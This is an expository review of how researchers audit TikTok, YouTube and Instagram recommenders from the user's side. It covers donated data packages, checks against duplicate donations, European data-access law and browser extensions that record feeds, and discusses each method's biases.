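# Auditing short-video recommenders with donated viewing data and browser extensions: methods, biases and validity

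## What an audit from the user's side tries to measure

A recommender is the software that picks the next video for each user of a platform such as TikTok, YouTube Shorts or Instagram Reels. Researchers outside the company cannot inspect it because the code and the records of which videos each person received stay on the platform's servers. In a user-side audit, researchers instead collect records of what appeared on consenting users' screens and use them to infer how the recommender picks videos.

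In autumn 2026 a political dispute in France depended on records of this kind, which nobody outside the platforms had. Clashes and vandalism had accompanied school blockades and then large demonstrations on 17 October. On 22 October the prime minister asked telecom operators to prepare to suspend TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, according to *TikTok a-t-il vraiment attisé les violences ?* (2026), an article from CNRS, France's national research organisation. The government never carried out the suspension. Those who supported it argued that social networks had helped rioters coordinate, had spread the violence through images, and had carried artificially amplified content.

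Benjamin Guinaudeau, Isabelle Guinaudeau and Hugo Subtil tested these arguments in *Violences sur TikTok* (2026), a note from CEPREMAP, a French economics research centre. They analysed 964,000 public TikTok videos about the protests, which were posted from France between 1 September and 29 October and drew 16 billion views. Videos showing violence received 14% of those views, compared with 32% for videos about the protesters' demands and 31% for humorous videos. Media organisations posted only 1.6% of the videos but received 56% of the views of those showing violence.

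A view count adds up views from everyone who watched, so it doesn't show how those views were distributed among people. Suppose 100 people each watch 100 protest videos, and 14% of the 10,000 views go to violent ones. Each person may have seen 14 violent videos, or 14 people may have seen only violent videos and the other 86 none. The public counts are the same either way, but anyone worried about how a feed affects the people who see the most violence would judge the two cases very differently.

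Guinaudeau, Guinaudeau and Subtil (2026) asked adults to donate their watch histories through the study's public website, *Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?*, where they wrote, "We know what was posted on TikTok, not what each person saw." A donor provides the link and date of every video that TikTok lists as shown since 1 January 2026, and may add likes, favourites and answers to a few questions. A later version of the site, *TikTok a-t-il alimenté les violences de l'automne 2026 ?* (2026), also requests Instagram histories.

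### How a short-video feed works

Platforms publish only outlines of their recommenders, but the outlines largely agree. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users. When a user opens the app or swipes down the feed, the phone sends a request to the server. The system narrows billions of videos to a few million candidates. For each candidate it predicts how this user would react, using the user's past behaviour, the features of the video, and circumstances such as place and time of day. It then combines the predictions into a score, which in its simplest form looks like this:

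score = w₁ × predicted viewing time + w₂ × predicted chance of a like + w₃ × predicted chance of a share + …

The platform sets the weights (the w's) to suit its business goals. It sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the phone.

TikTok's introduction to its recommender lists the same steps and adds two. A similarity check replaces top-ranked videos that are too alike, for instance because they use the same sound. Other rules exclude some videos entirely, such as those from users under 16. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* likewise describes a system that makes predictions and then computes a relevance score for the top 200 videos. An auditor sees only the combined result of all these steps. A topic may be missing from a feed because of low predicted interest, a rule, or a shortage of eligible videos.

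The user then sees the videos one at a time. Each fills the screen and plays automatically, and the user either stays or swipes on. Likes and comments are too rare for a recommender to learn much from them, so viewing time has become the standard proxy for interest, as *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) explains. *Beyond a Scalar* (2026) gives an example of why this proxy is imperfect: ten seconds nearly completes a 12-second video but is an early exit from a 60-second one. TikTok (2023) has said that finishing a longer video is a strong sign of interest and carries more weight than, for example, the viewer and creator living in the same country. The recommender uses these reactions in its next predictions, so the feed partly reflects the user's earlier behaviour.

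A short-video history is especially useful to an auditor because users of a full-screen feed have to start watching a video in order to reject it, so the history can include the videos they rejected. On a page of twenty thumbnails, a user can click one and pass over the other nineteen, and the viewing history records only the click. Luo and colleagues report that a typical user's feed runs to about 400 videos a day, of which the user watches about 120 for five seconds or more. The other 280 or so are also impressions, since an impression is one showing of a video to a user, whether or not the user watches it. Platforms log viewing time for nearly every impression, according to *Beyond a Scalar*.

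What the server sends still does not exactly match what the user sees. *Generative Flow Networks for Personalized Multimedia Systems* (2025) describes how phones fetch upcoming videos in advance so that a swipe brings up the next one without delay. If the user closes the app before reaching some of these videos, they were sent but never seen. Because videos arrive in batches, a swipe on the third video may also come too late to change the fourth.

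### Four sources of evidence

Two of the four ways researchers can collect data on a feed are data donation and recording software. In data donation, participants obtain their own data from the platform and pass a chosen part of it to the researchers. European data protection law gives them the right to a copy, which platforms provide as a file called a data download package. Its viewing log, a time-ordered list of videos, can go back months and describes the habits of real people. But the platform decides what goes into the file, and *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating it as a neutral or complete record. Recording software, such as a browser extension or a phone app, captures the feed as it appears and can record details missing from the package. However, it captures nothing from before the day it was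 installed, and participants who know they are being observed may scroll differently.

Researchers program sock puppet accounts to imitate users. They decide exactly what each account watches, skips and likes, so two accounts can differ in only one respect. These accounts lack the history and variety of real ones, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that results from such audits reproduce poorly and quickly go out of date.

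The platform's data cover every user and every impression, and only the platform can change the ranking for a random subset of users. Outsiders can get a fraction of these data through research interfaces, which mostly offer public content, or through the European Union's Digital Services Act, which sets out a process for vetted researchers to get non-public data from the largest platforms. Zhao and colleagues regard that route as a complement to donation. It suits questions about whole populations, whereas donation starts with a known person, who can also answer a survey or donate data from other platforms.

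### Three kinds of claim

It helps to distinguish claims about exposure, personalisation and response, because reports on recommenders often move from one kind of claim to another that needs much stronger evidence.

An exposure claim describes what participants saw. In *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023) collected viewing logs from 347 TikTok users and found that only 10.3% of their video views were of accounts they already followed. Such a figure requires reasonably complete logs and correct labels. Extending it to all TikTok users also requires participants who resemble those users in the relevant respects. The French researchers' open question about violent videos is also about exposure.

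Claims about personalisation concern how much people's feeds differ because of who they are or what they have done. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same donated logs. The paper classed a video as "exploitation" of known interests if it matched the user's earlier behaviour, for instance by sharing a hashtag with a video the user had recently liked, and as "exploration" otherwise. Between 30% and 50% of the first thousand videos in a user's history counted as exploitation. This figure is hard to interpret alone, because two videos with a popular hashtag will often match by chance. The study therefore applied the same measure to two baselines with little or no personalisation, a randomised feed and the feeds of five automated accounts that each went through 1,000 videos.

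A response claim is a claim about what a user's action causes the recommender to do. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (July 2026) reported on an audit by computer scientists at Northwestern University, who asked whether TikTok users can steer their For You feed with negative feedback. They found that negative feedback changes the feed, but that the effect fades unless the user keeps giving it. Such a finding depends on a comparison with the feed the same user would have received without the feedback, which no viewing log contains.

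The missing comparison matters because of confounding, in which a common cause makes one thing look like the cause of another. Suppose a user likes three football videos in the week of a cup final and sees more football the week after. The likes may have changed the feed, but the final may have prompted the likes and also filled the platform with football. View counts are ambiguous in a similar way. CEPREMAP's note compared videos from the same accounts and found that showing violence was associated with 34% fewer views for small creators and 40% more for media organisations. A ranking rule against violent footage from unknown accounts would reduce small creators' views, but so would viewers swiping such footage away. Zannettou and colleagues make the broader point that outsiders can hardly tell whether a TikTok video is popular because users engaged with it or because the algorithm amplified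 it.

Randomisation removes this problem. In the experiment that Luo and colleagues analysed, the Chinese platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to a treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small constant to the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep, until each treated user had received one. In the study's sample, 18.48% of the treatment group received such a video, against 2.26% of the control group. Late-night use among treated users rose by 14.75% in the campaign week, the opposite of the stated aim, and stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Because assignment was random, the campaign must have caused the difference. The researchers' explanation is that the recommender had learned of an unmet taste for celebrity content. To support this, they needed the platform's internal logs of how the mix of recommended videos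 changed. An outside auditor can't randomly boost videos in the platform's rankings and doesn't have access to those logs.

### From population to claim

Every audit that starts from users follows the same steps. Researchers start with a population they want to study, recruit a panel (the participants whose data they collect), and obtain a viewing log from each member. They enrich the logs with metadata (facts about each video, such as creator, caption and length) and with labels for each video's content. They then compute a measure from the enriched logs and base a claim on it.

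The study by Zannettou and colleagues covers all of these links. The researchers aimed Facebook advertisements at adults in the United States with an interest in TikTok, and also recruited through Twitter. Slightly more than half of the resulting panel lived in Africa, which the researchers attributed to the payment offered. The logs held 9.2 million views, each recorded as a URL and a starting time. Enrichment succeeded for 83.4% of the 4.9 million distinct videos; the rest had disappeared or become private. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), a smaller TikTok study, recovered about 70% of each participant's videos on average. Zannettou and colleagues took the gap between two starting times as the viewing time and divided it by the video's length to measure attention. A value of 100% or more means that the user watched to the end. Participants finished about 45% of their videos, a share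 that stayed stable, while the number they watched per day roughly doubled within 80 days.

The researchers inferred from this pattern that TikTok's recommender probably prioritizes time on the platform and likes over completed views. The pattern is solid enough for these 347 people, but the inference is weaker because, as the researchers point out, everyone in the panel was still an active TikTok user at the time of the study. The data exclude people who had lost interest and left, and use can rise among those who stay regardless of what the recommender is built to achieve.

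*A framework for digital trace data collection through data donation* (Boeschoten, Ausloos and colleagues, 2020) keeps track of such problems by adapting the total error framework from survey research, which lists the errors that each step of data collection can add. (*TED-On* (2019) does the same for traces of online behaviour in general.) Errors of representation concern who ends up in the data, and errors of measurement concern how well the data capture what is being studied. The table applies the framework to the question the French researchers left open: what share of the videos that adults in France saw during the protests showed violence?

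| Link in the chain | Errors in the framework | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Population to panel | Representation: coverage, sampling, nonresponse, compliance | The appeal never reaches some users; others ignore it, or give up while waiting for the platform's file |
| Panel to log | Representation: consent. Measurement: measurement error, extraction | A donor withholds part of the history; the platform's file lacks some views; the researchers' script overlooks a file |
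| Log to enriched log | Measurement: algorithmic error, integration | A classifier labels a peaceful march as violent; a faulty time stamp puts a view on the wrong day |
| Enriched log to measure | Measurement: construct error | The measure counts videos that the donor swiped away at once as videos "seen" |
| Measure to claim | None; the framework stops earlier | Researchers credit the recommender with a rise that the news caused |

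Nonresponse, compliance and consent error together make up most of what later sections treat as nonparticipation bias, the error that arises because donors differ from non-donors. Consent error also covers omission, where a donor deletes entries from a package before sending it. Boeschoten and colleagues note that platforms can leave data out as well, and that either kind of gap biases the results if the missing entries differ from the rest, as they do when a donor removes embarrassing videos.

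The framework has no separate entry for videos that become unavailable before anyone looks them up. This loss can occur with TikTok packages because they contain only links, whereas the framework's worked example uses Instagram photographs, which are included in the package. The framework also deliberately leaves out modelling and inference, the steps that lead from a measure to a claim. This omission matters little for claims about exposure, since a correct measure on a representative panel already provides most of the answer. But a claim about response can fail because of faulty modelling or inference even when every donor's log is complete.

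## How viewing logs are requested, checked and donated

Donating a viewing log takes several days because the user has to wait for the platform's file. The user must then download it before it expires. Donors can make a mistake or give up at any step.

### From request to upload

A TikTok user can request their data in the app or on the website. In January 2025, the steps were to open the settings from the profile picture, choose "Download your data" under Privacy, select the data wanted and send the request (Fortune, 2025). The user also chooses a file format, either JSON, a structured text format that programs can read reliably, or plain text, which is easier for people to read. If a donor picks plain text, the researchers' software may not be able to process the file.

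Donors can also request the wrong data. The Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that promotes the movement of personal data between services, tried two request options for *Tiktok Video Browsing History*. The "All data" file included the viewing history, but the file from a custom request for "Activity" did not. A donor who chose the narrower request to protect their privacy could wait several days for a file without any viewing history.

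Hase, Ausloos and colleagues reviewed the experience of twelve donation projects in *Fulfilling data access obligations* (2024). In May 2024, some of the researchers also requested their own files from six platforms. The table shows what they found for the three platforms with large short-video feeds.

| | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where users can make the request | App or browser | App or browser | Browser only |
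| How they can narrow it | By type of data | By type of data and period | By type of data |
| Formats | JSON or plain text | JSON or HTML | JSON or HTML, depending on the data |
| Notice that the file is ready | Push notification | Email | Email |
| Time to download it | 4 to 5 days | 4 days | 7 days |

European law gives a platform about a month to answer a request for personal data. In a donation campaign run by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, TikTok usually took three to four days, according to *What does TikTok know about you?* Neither the donor nor the researchers know in advance when the file will be ready, and it can be downloaded for only a few days. People who rarely open the app may miss the notification. In some of the earlier projects that Hase and colleagues reviewed, TikTok sent no notification.

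Studies have handled the wait for TikTok's data file in different ways. In the University of Chicago study *Investigating Usage of TikTok for Information and Advice-Seeking*, Ur, Bryson and Jennings pay participants in stages. Participants earn $1 for completing a short survey and requesting their data from TikTok. When the file is ready, they return through a saved personal link and earn $12 for donating it and completing a second survey. They repeat both stages two weeks later, for a total of $26. AlgorithmWatch's app, DataSkop, sent the request to TikTok automatically and told users when the file arrived. It then showed them charts of their activity over the past 90 days before asking whether they wanted to donate.

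After downloading the file, the donor opens the study's web page and selects it. In the most common design, a script in the donor's browser then unpacks the file, extracts only the data the study needs and displays it. The donor can review this data and, with some tools, delete entries. Nothing leaves the device until the donor agrees to send it. Filtering the file on the device also protects other people, since the full package can contain private messages from friends who never agreed to take part in the study.

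Participants who are asked to consent to sharing each part of their data can't always refuse a part and stay in the study. The Chicago study asks for explicit consent to each part, but anyone who withholds the viewing history, search history or advertising interests can't continue past the first survey.

### What a TikTok package contains

The table summarises the main parts of the full package, based on the field list on TikTok's developer page *Data Types* and the description by Zannettou and colleagues.

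| Part of the package | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Viewing history ("Browsing History") | The time each view began and a link to the video |
| Likes | Time and link to the video |
| Favourites | Time and link to the saved video, sound, hashtag or effect |
| Shares | Time, content shared, link, and method, such as WhatsApp |
| Comments | Time and text, but not the video commented on |
| Searches | Time and search term |
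| Following and followers | Date and username |
| Live streams | Streams watched, with the user's comments and questions |
| Settings | Chosen interests, video languages, keywords filtered out of the feed, privacy choices |
| Advertising | Interest categories, and events on other apps and websites, with date and source |
| Logins and device | Time, IP address, device model, network type, mobile carrier, advertising identifiers |
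| Profile and posts | Username, email, phone number, date of birth; links to the user's own videos and their settings |
| Direct messages | Time, sender and text |
| Shopping | Orders, delivery addresses, last four digits of payment cards |

The viewing history matters most to an audit, but it is one of the least detailed parts of the donated data. It doesn't include a video's creator, caption or topic. According to the Data Transfer Initiative, it also omits the time spent on a video and whether the video came from the For You feed, so auditors can't use it to distinguish videos the recommender chose from those a friend sent.

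Other parts of the package can supply some of this context. The dates of follows show whether the donor already followed a video's creator when the view began, and Zannettou and colleagues used them to separate followed accounts from the rest. A search made seconds before a view suggests that the donor found the video by searching. Comments are less useful because researchers would have to use their timing to guess which video they belonged to. But each extra part reveals more about the donor, so researchers have to justify asking for it.

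### A worked case: 347 paid donations

Zannettou and colleagues built their own donation site, Social Media Donator, and recruited donors in January and February 2022. They collected 9.2 million views dated between 26 July 2020 and 21 February 2022.

Before anything left the donor's device, the site removed profile information, direct messages, uploaded videos, IP addresses, device details, purchases and account status. Donors who distrusted the site could do the same offline with a Python script. The site identified each donation by a hash, a code computed from the donor's email address. The hash hides the address from a casual reader, but anyone with a list of email addresses can compute their hashes and look for a match.

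Donors had to share their viewing history, which earned them $5. They could add ten other parts, such as likes, searches and followed accounts, for $1 each, except that comments earned $2 if donors included the text as well as the times. A donation could earn between $5 and $16, and an optional survey added $4. The site warned donors when a part might reveal someone's identity. The warning for searches gave the example of looking for videos of a relative's small sports team.

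Almost all participants donated almost all the data requested, and 95% of donations included search history, the part withheld most often. The researchers paid out $6,900 in gift cards, close to the maximum of $20 per person. They took this to mean that most participants thought the money was worth the disclosure. But every donor saw the same prices, so the study can't show how many would have shared these data for less, or whether they considered each part at all. The researchers call for work on how price affects donation.

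### Catching duplicate and invented logs

Payment also attracted people who wanted to be paid more than once. Some sent the same file under several email addresses. Others donated, used TikTok for a few more days and donated again. A few opened new accounts, watched a handful of videos and tried to donate the logs.

To catch repeated files, the site compared every donation with every other, which for 347 donations means about 60,000 pairs. It used the Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined:

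J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index, J, is the number of videos two logs share divided by the number of distinct videos across both. It is 0 for logs with nothing in common and 1 for logs with identical sets of videos. Suppose a donor sends a history of 10,000 videos, watches 700 new ones over the next week and sends the longer history under another address. The two logs share 10,000 of 10,700 videos, so J is 0.93. Two strangers who each watched 10,000 videos, with only 500 viral hits in common, share 500 of 19,500, so J is 0.03.

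The site calculated J once for the video links and once for the timestamps. If either value exceeded 0.2, the researchers inspected the pair by hand before paying. They found 31 duplicates or near-duplicates, all with a similarity of 0.9 or more. Paying for them would have cost $571. If the researchers had missed them, they would have made up about 8% of all donations and given some people's viewing habits double weight.

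To exclude new accounts, the site rejected any log with less than three months between its first and last view. To detect invented links, the researchers checked what share of each donor's videos they could find on TikTok. Some real videos disappear, but almost none of the videos in a log full of made-up links would be found. The researchers found at least 70% of the videos in every donation, with a median of 90%, and concluded that nobody had sent a fabricated log.

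These checks catch careless cheating better than careful cheating. Jaccard similarity is low whenever one log is much smaller than the other. If someone donates a history of 10,000 videos and then an excerpt of 1,500, J is only 0.15, although the excerpt contains nothing new. Dividing the overlap by the size of the smaller log would expose this trick. It would still miss a donor who split one long history into consecutive halves, because the halves would share few links and no timestamps. Each half would also pass the activity rule if it covered three months. Researchers could look for such pairs by comparing the lists of followed accounts, which 98% of these donors agreed to share.

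The activity rule depends only on the first and last view, so an account that played a few videos in October and a few in January would pass. The rule also excludes honest newcomers, so the panel contains nobody who had joined TikTok within the previous three months.

Looking up a video shows that it exists, but not that the donor watched it. Someone could pass this check by copying real links from public TikTok pages and adding plausible times, by submitting a friend's genuine file, or by donating the log of an account that a program had scrolled for months. A stronger check would compare parts of the data package with each other. For instance, most likes should occur while the donor is viewing the liked video, so a forger who invented a viewing history would also have to invent matching likes. This check requires donors to share more than their viewing history.

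### Donation software and changing file formats

Research teams can now build on general tools such as Port, an open-source program based on the framework of Boeschoten and colleagues. A team writes a script that runs on the participant's device and extracts the data the team needs. A German panel study, *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, used Port to collect data packages from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Participants first said which platforms they would donate from, and Port then requested only those packages. They could search the extracted data and delete entries one at a time or in groups before sending the rest. The study paid 5 euros for a first donation and 3 euros for each further one.

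The Data Donation Module, from the University of Zurich, also works in the browser. A team defines a "blueprint" for each kind of data it wants and gives it a name that participants can see, such as "Watch History" (University of Zurich, *Data Donation Configuration*). The software, which the Chicago study uses, includes a questionnaire and lets participants return when their file is ready. The university's Data Donation Lab has also supported journalists. *Political content on tiktok* (University of Zurich, 2025) describes how the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and its partners collected For You feeds and voting preferences from 681 TikTok users around Germany's 2025 federal election.

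CANDOR, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2026, lets participants choose the platforms, types of data and periods they will share. They then upload the archive through a personal link. A public-facing server holds it briefly and passes it to a protected server, where the software removes identifying details. CANDOR records each participant's choices, so researchers can tell data that a donor withheld from data missing for other reasons. Inspecting individual records isn't yet a core feature, so donors can exclude a whole month more easily than a single search.

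Zhao and colleagues defend processing on a server because some research needs the content of messages, images or videos. If a program removes message text on the participant's device, for example, researchers cannot tell support from hostility. The argument is weaker for an audit of a short-video feed, because a viewing history contains no such content and researchers can fetch the videos from TikTok afterwards. CANDOR's own TikTok module does this to analyse the images, speech and on-screen text of videos.

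Where the data are processed matters more when a platform changes its files. During the second round of the German study, in February and March 2025, Facebook changed the structure of its data package. The extraction script then failed to retrieve usable data from an unknown number of donations. The recorded share of Facebook users who donated fell from 6.8% in the first round to 4.8% in the second, while the shares for the other three platforms rose. An analyst who didn't know about the change could have mistaken the software failure for a loss of trust in Facebook or in the study.

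Processing on the device makes a script failure hard to repair, because researchers never receive the original files and can't run a corrected script on them. A team that keeps the raw archives can do so, but it must protect far more sensitive material. Either way, researchers can catch failures early by requesting packages from their own accounts throughout the collection period and testing the script on each one.

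The Facebook case was not unusual. In another project that Hase and colleagues reviewed, Google began supplying different file formats in the middle of the study and did not answer the researchers' questions about it. Google also translates file names into the user's language, and Instagram translates variable names, so a script written for English packages may find nothing in a German one. Hase and colleagues want platforms to announce changes at least 30 days ahead.

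### The law on access to data

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives European users the right to a copy of all the personal data a company processes about them. Article 12 requires the company to make access easy and the information intelligible. The EU's Court of Justice has confirmed that users don't have to give a reason for a request, so they may request a file purely to donate it. Article 20 adds a right to data portability, which applies only to data the user provided. Regulators take this to include activity logs but not the company's inferences. The company must supply this data in a machine-readable format and let the user pass it to someone else.

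People can currently request their data for any reason, but this may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse, or charge for, requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. Read broadly, this could include requests made only for a study.

It is also hard for outsiders to check whether platforms honour a user's right to all their data. In all twelve projects that Hase and colleagues reviewed, the researchers could not tell whether the packages were complete, because platforms do not publish a full list of what they store. Enforcement has been slow. In August 2025, Austria's data protection authority ordered Google to give a YouTube user full access to their data, following a complaint made in 2019.

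The Digital Markets Act goes further for the largest platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Under Article 6(9), users can have their data sent free to a third party of their choice, continuously and in real time. TikTok's Data Portability API lets an approved app receive a user's data once or repeatedly. In a donation study, this could spare donors the manual download and the risk of missing the deadline. An API request also expires four days after the data are ready, but a program can collect the data immediately.

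TikTok decides which apps may use the interface, so researchers need its permission to audit it by this route. TikTok's *Data Portability Application Guidelines*, updated in November 2026, require applicants to justify each category of data separately, supply mock-ups of the screens users will see and explain how users can have their data deleted. The login through which users give consent needs its own approval. According to TikTok's *Data Portability FAQ*, the application review may take three to four weeks, and TikTok can later revoke access if an app breaches the terms.

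The interface is also less selective than Port or the Data Donation Module. The narrowest category that includes the viewing history, "Activity", also includes searches, comments and purchases. TikTok sends all of this data straight to the approved app, so donors can't remove anything on their own device first.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which covers researcher access, applies to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Qualifying researchers can get public data, which the law firm Slaughter and May describes as data visible on the platform's public interface, such as the number of likes or comments on a post. Access to non-public data requires vetting by a national regulator and a project that concerns systemic risks in the EU. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* reports that the detailed rules for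 non-public data came into force on 29 October 2025. An auditor could use this route to request details that the TikTok package lacks, such as the part of the app in which each video appeared. The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

The European Commission has begun to enforce researchers' access to public data. In October 2025 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta had not given researchers adequate access. Four platforms had by then received such findings, according to the Commission. If it confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It has since accepted commitments from Meta, but these cover reports of illegal content and complaints about moderation, according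 to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. None of these cases concerns the files that users download, so a researcher whose donors receive incomplete packages still has to rely on the GDPR.

Users in the United States have no general federal right to a copy of their data, though California and several other states grant one. The country also has no counterpart to Article 40. Platforms have nevertheless offered the download tool well beyond the places where the GDPR requires it. American TikTok users could use it in January 2025, the Chicago study depends on it, and many of the donors to Zannettou and colleagues lived in Africa. But where no law requires the tool, a platform can remove it or cut the viewing history from the file, and donors and researchers would have no legal claim to get it back.

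## How browser extensions and phone recording capture a feed

Researchers who need details missing from a data download package can record the feed on the participant's own device. On a computer, they usually use a browser extension, a small program that the participant adds to a browser such as Chrome and that can read the pages they open. Phones are much harder to record, which is a serious limitation because most people watch short videos on them.

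### From installation to upload

The participant installs the extension from the browser's online store and gives it permission to read certain websites. Some researchers ask for permission to record all browsing. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used an extension that logged the address and time of every page 1,181 Americans visited between July and December 2020, and saved a copy of each YouTube video page. Because the extension also logged visits to other sites, the researchers could see that viewers often reached extremist videos through links from outside YouTube.

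Other extensions collect far less. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built *TikTok Feed Detector* to check that participants in an experiment on short videos and cognition were really watching TikTok. According to its Chrome Web Store listing, updated in April 2026, the extension measures how long the session lasts and when the participant swipes, stores this data on the computer, and uploads a summary at the end. This intrudes little on participants' privacy, but a record of swipes can't show what was in the feed.

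Researchers also have to link each log to the right person's survey answers. Chrome's store can't pass a participant number to a newly installed extension. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a guide to running experiments on feeds, recommends saving the number in a cookie before installation so that the extension can collect it afterwards. The link breaks if someone takes the survey in one browser and installs the extension in another.

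A browser extension can read a page's elements, the blocks of HTML that the browser turns into text, pictures and buttons. *Counting How the Seconds Count*, a University of Illinois study, used an extension on TikTok's website that looked for the elements containing each video's ID and sent the IDs and viewing times to the researchers' server.

Alternatively, the extension can copy data from the platform's server before the page displays it. It replaces the browser function that requests new data with a version that also passes each response to the extension. Piccardi and colleagues explain that researchers then have to work out the format of the platform's messages, but can also log likes and shares without separate code for every button. *SILC* (2026), a study of video delivery, used an extension that read and reordered the lists of upcoming videos TikTok sends to the browser.

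Whichever method they use, researchers must decide when a video counts as shown. TikTok's website loaded 5 to 11 videos at a time in the Illinois study, and a user who leaves after the first video of a batch of 11 never sees the other ten. Participants averaged between 22 and 31 videos in a ten-minute session, so counting ten unseen videos would inflate the total by roughly 30% to 45%. Counting them is an error when measuring exposure, but they are useful evidence about personalisation because the recommender selected them for that user. An extension should therefore record both what the server sent and what reached the visible part of the page.

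Determining whether a video was visible is fairly simple in a full-screen feed, which displays one at a time. On a page of thumbnails, researchers need a rule, such as counting a thumbnail if at least half of it was visible for one second. A stricter rule gives fewer impressions from the same session. Even then, as Chen and colleagues point out, nobody can verify that a user saw everything that appeared on screen.

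Viewing time is also hard to measure. Chen and colleagues measured the time spent on a page as the gap between opening it and opening the next. Their extension also recorded every switch between tabs, which the browser's own history does not. Without these records, a video left open while the user read the news in another tab would count as watched the whole time. To limit the effect of idle computers, they capped the time at the video's length. This cap can undercount viewing time for short videos, which usually restart when they end. If someone watches a 12-second video three times, a capped log shows 12 seconds instead of 36.

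The extension then removes personal data and uploads the rest. Tracking Exposed, a free-software project that built recording tools for Facebook, YouTube and later TikTok, gave each YouTube contributor a random identifier with no link to their Google account. The project still treated the logs as needing protection under European data law, because a sequence of videos can reveal a person's behaviour even without a name. Contributors could see and control their own records. *OtherTube* (2022), an extension through which people exchange YouTube recommendations with strangers, let users remove individual recommendations before anyone else saw them. In an audit, this option would protect participants but create the same omission problem that affects donated packages.

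### What an extension adds to a viewing log

An extension can record where a recommendation appeared and whether the user ignored it. OtherTube collected the top two or three rows of YouTube's homepage at each visit. Chen and colleagues captured an average of 17.9 recommendations beside each video, including those that the participant didn't click. They could therefore establish that YouTube rarely recommended videos from extremist channels to people who didn't subscribe to such channels. With only a watch history, they couldn't have ruled out that YouTube had offered these videos and participants had declined them. This advantage is smaller in a full-screen feed, because the watch history usually includes the videos that users rejected.

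Short-video auditors gain more from exact timing and from knowing which part of the site a video came from. In the Illinois study, researchers asked participants to stay on the For You page and so knew that TikTok's recommender had selected the videos.

An extension can also save a video's metadata when someone watches it. The Tracking Exposed tool for YouTube extracted the title, description, author, and view, like and comment counts from each video page. If researchers instead look up a donated link six months later, the view count may have grown from 2,000 to 2 million, and they can't tell from the later figure whether the recommender promoted an obscure video or one that was already popular.

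### Recording failures that look like behaviour

An extension that searches for a particular page element finds nothing if the platform renames it. The log then looks like that of a participant who stopped watching. Tools that read data from the server can fail in the same way when the platform changes its message format. Piccardi and colleagues have found in their experience that these formats stay stable for long periods but can change without warning, so they advise researchers to monitor their extensions throughout a study. The Illinois team excluded some sessions from its results, partly because data did not record as expected.

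Logged-out sessions cause a less visible error. An extension that identifies the browser rather than the account, as the Tracking Exposed tool did, will record logged-out visits, and visits by other people in the household, in the same log as the participant's personal feed. Both would make the feed look less personalised than it is. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording whether the page shows a login button. Chen and colleagues used a similar method to identify the channels participants followed, checking whether the button on each video page was labelled "Subscribe" or "Subscribed".

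### Reports that volunteers choose to make

The studies above tried to log everything participants did on a site. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, instead built RegretsReporter, an extension that let volunteers report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Each report contained the video's title, description, view count and link, along with how the volunteer had reached it. Volunteers could also send a trail of up to five YouTube pages from the previous five hours. For all other viewing, the extension sent only a count of videos.

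Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) drew on 37,380 volunteers who installed the extension. Of these, 1,662 (4.4%) filed a total of 3,362 reports. Mozilla excluded two people from the analysis because they submitted 231 and 109 reports, far more than anyone else. It calculated how often regrets occurred using the number of videos watched, including by volunteers who reported nothing. But someone who has forgotten about the extension will keep watching videos without reporting any, so Mozilla stopped counting a volunteer's viewing after 56 days without a report. A longer cutoff would have lowered the calculated rate of regrets.

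Mozilla found that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a video that YouTube had recommended than one they had searched for. This comparison takes the amount of viewing into account, so it is more informative about the recommender than the share of reports that concerned recommended videos, which was 71%. YouTube has said that recommendations account for at least 70% of viewing time, so recommended videos might make up about 70% of reports even if people regretted them no more often than other videos.

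Even the 40% difference reflects both how often people regret videos and how readily they report them. Someone who joins an investigation of YouTube's recommender may report a bad recommendation but blame themselves for a bad search result and not report it. The same problem affects Mozilla's finding that the rate of regrets was 60% higher in countries where English is not a primary language. Volunteers in those countries may have had worse recommendations or been more willing to report them. Mozilla lists reporting bias among the study's limitations.

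Complete logging avoids this bias, but researchers must decide in advance what to look for. Chen and colleagues used lists of 322 "alternative" and 290 extremist channels that earlier researchers and other experts had identified. Only 3% of participants who didn't subscribe to any of these channels watched one of their videos after a recommendation. Mozilla's volunteers could report anything, including disturbing cartoons that would never appear on a list of extremist channels, so the two findings are compatible. Mozilla estimated that only 12.2% of the reported videos either broke YouTube's rules or should not have been recommended under them. Volunteers' reports are better than complete logs for discovering problems that researchers hadn't thought of, but worse for measuring how common a known problem is.

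### How being watched may change viewing

People who know that software is recording them may behave differently, a change known as the Hawthorne effect. They might skip embarrassing videos, watch more patiently than usual, or move their private viewing to a phone. In the last case, the extension would miss that viewing and record a tidier feed.

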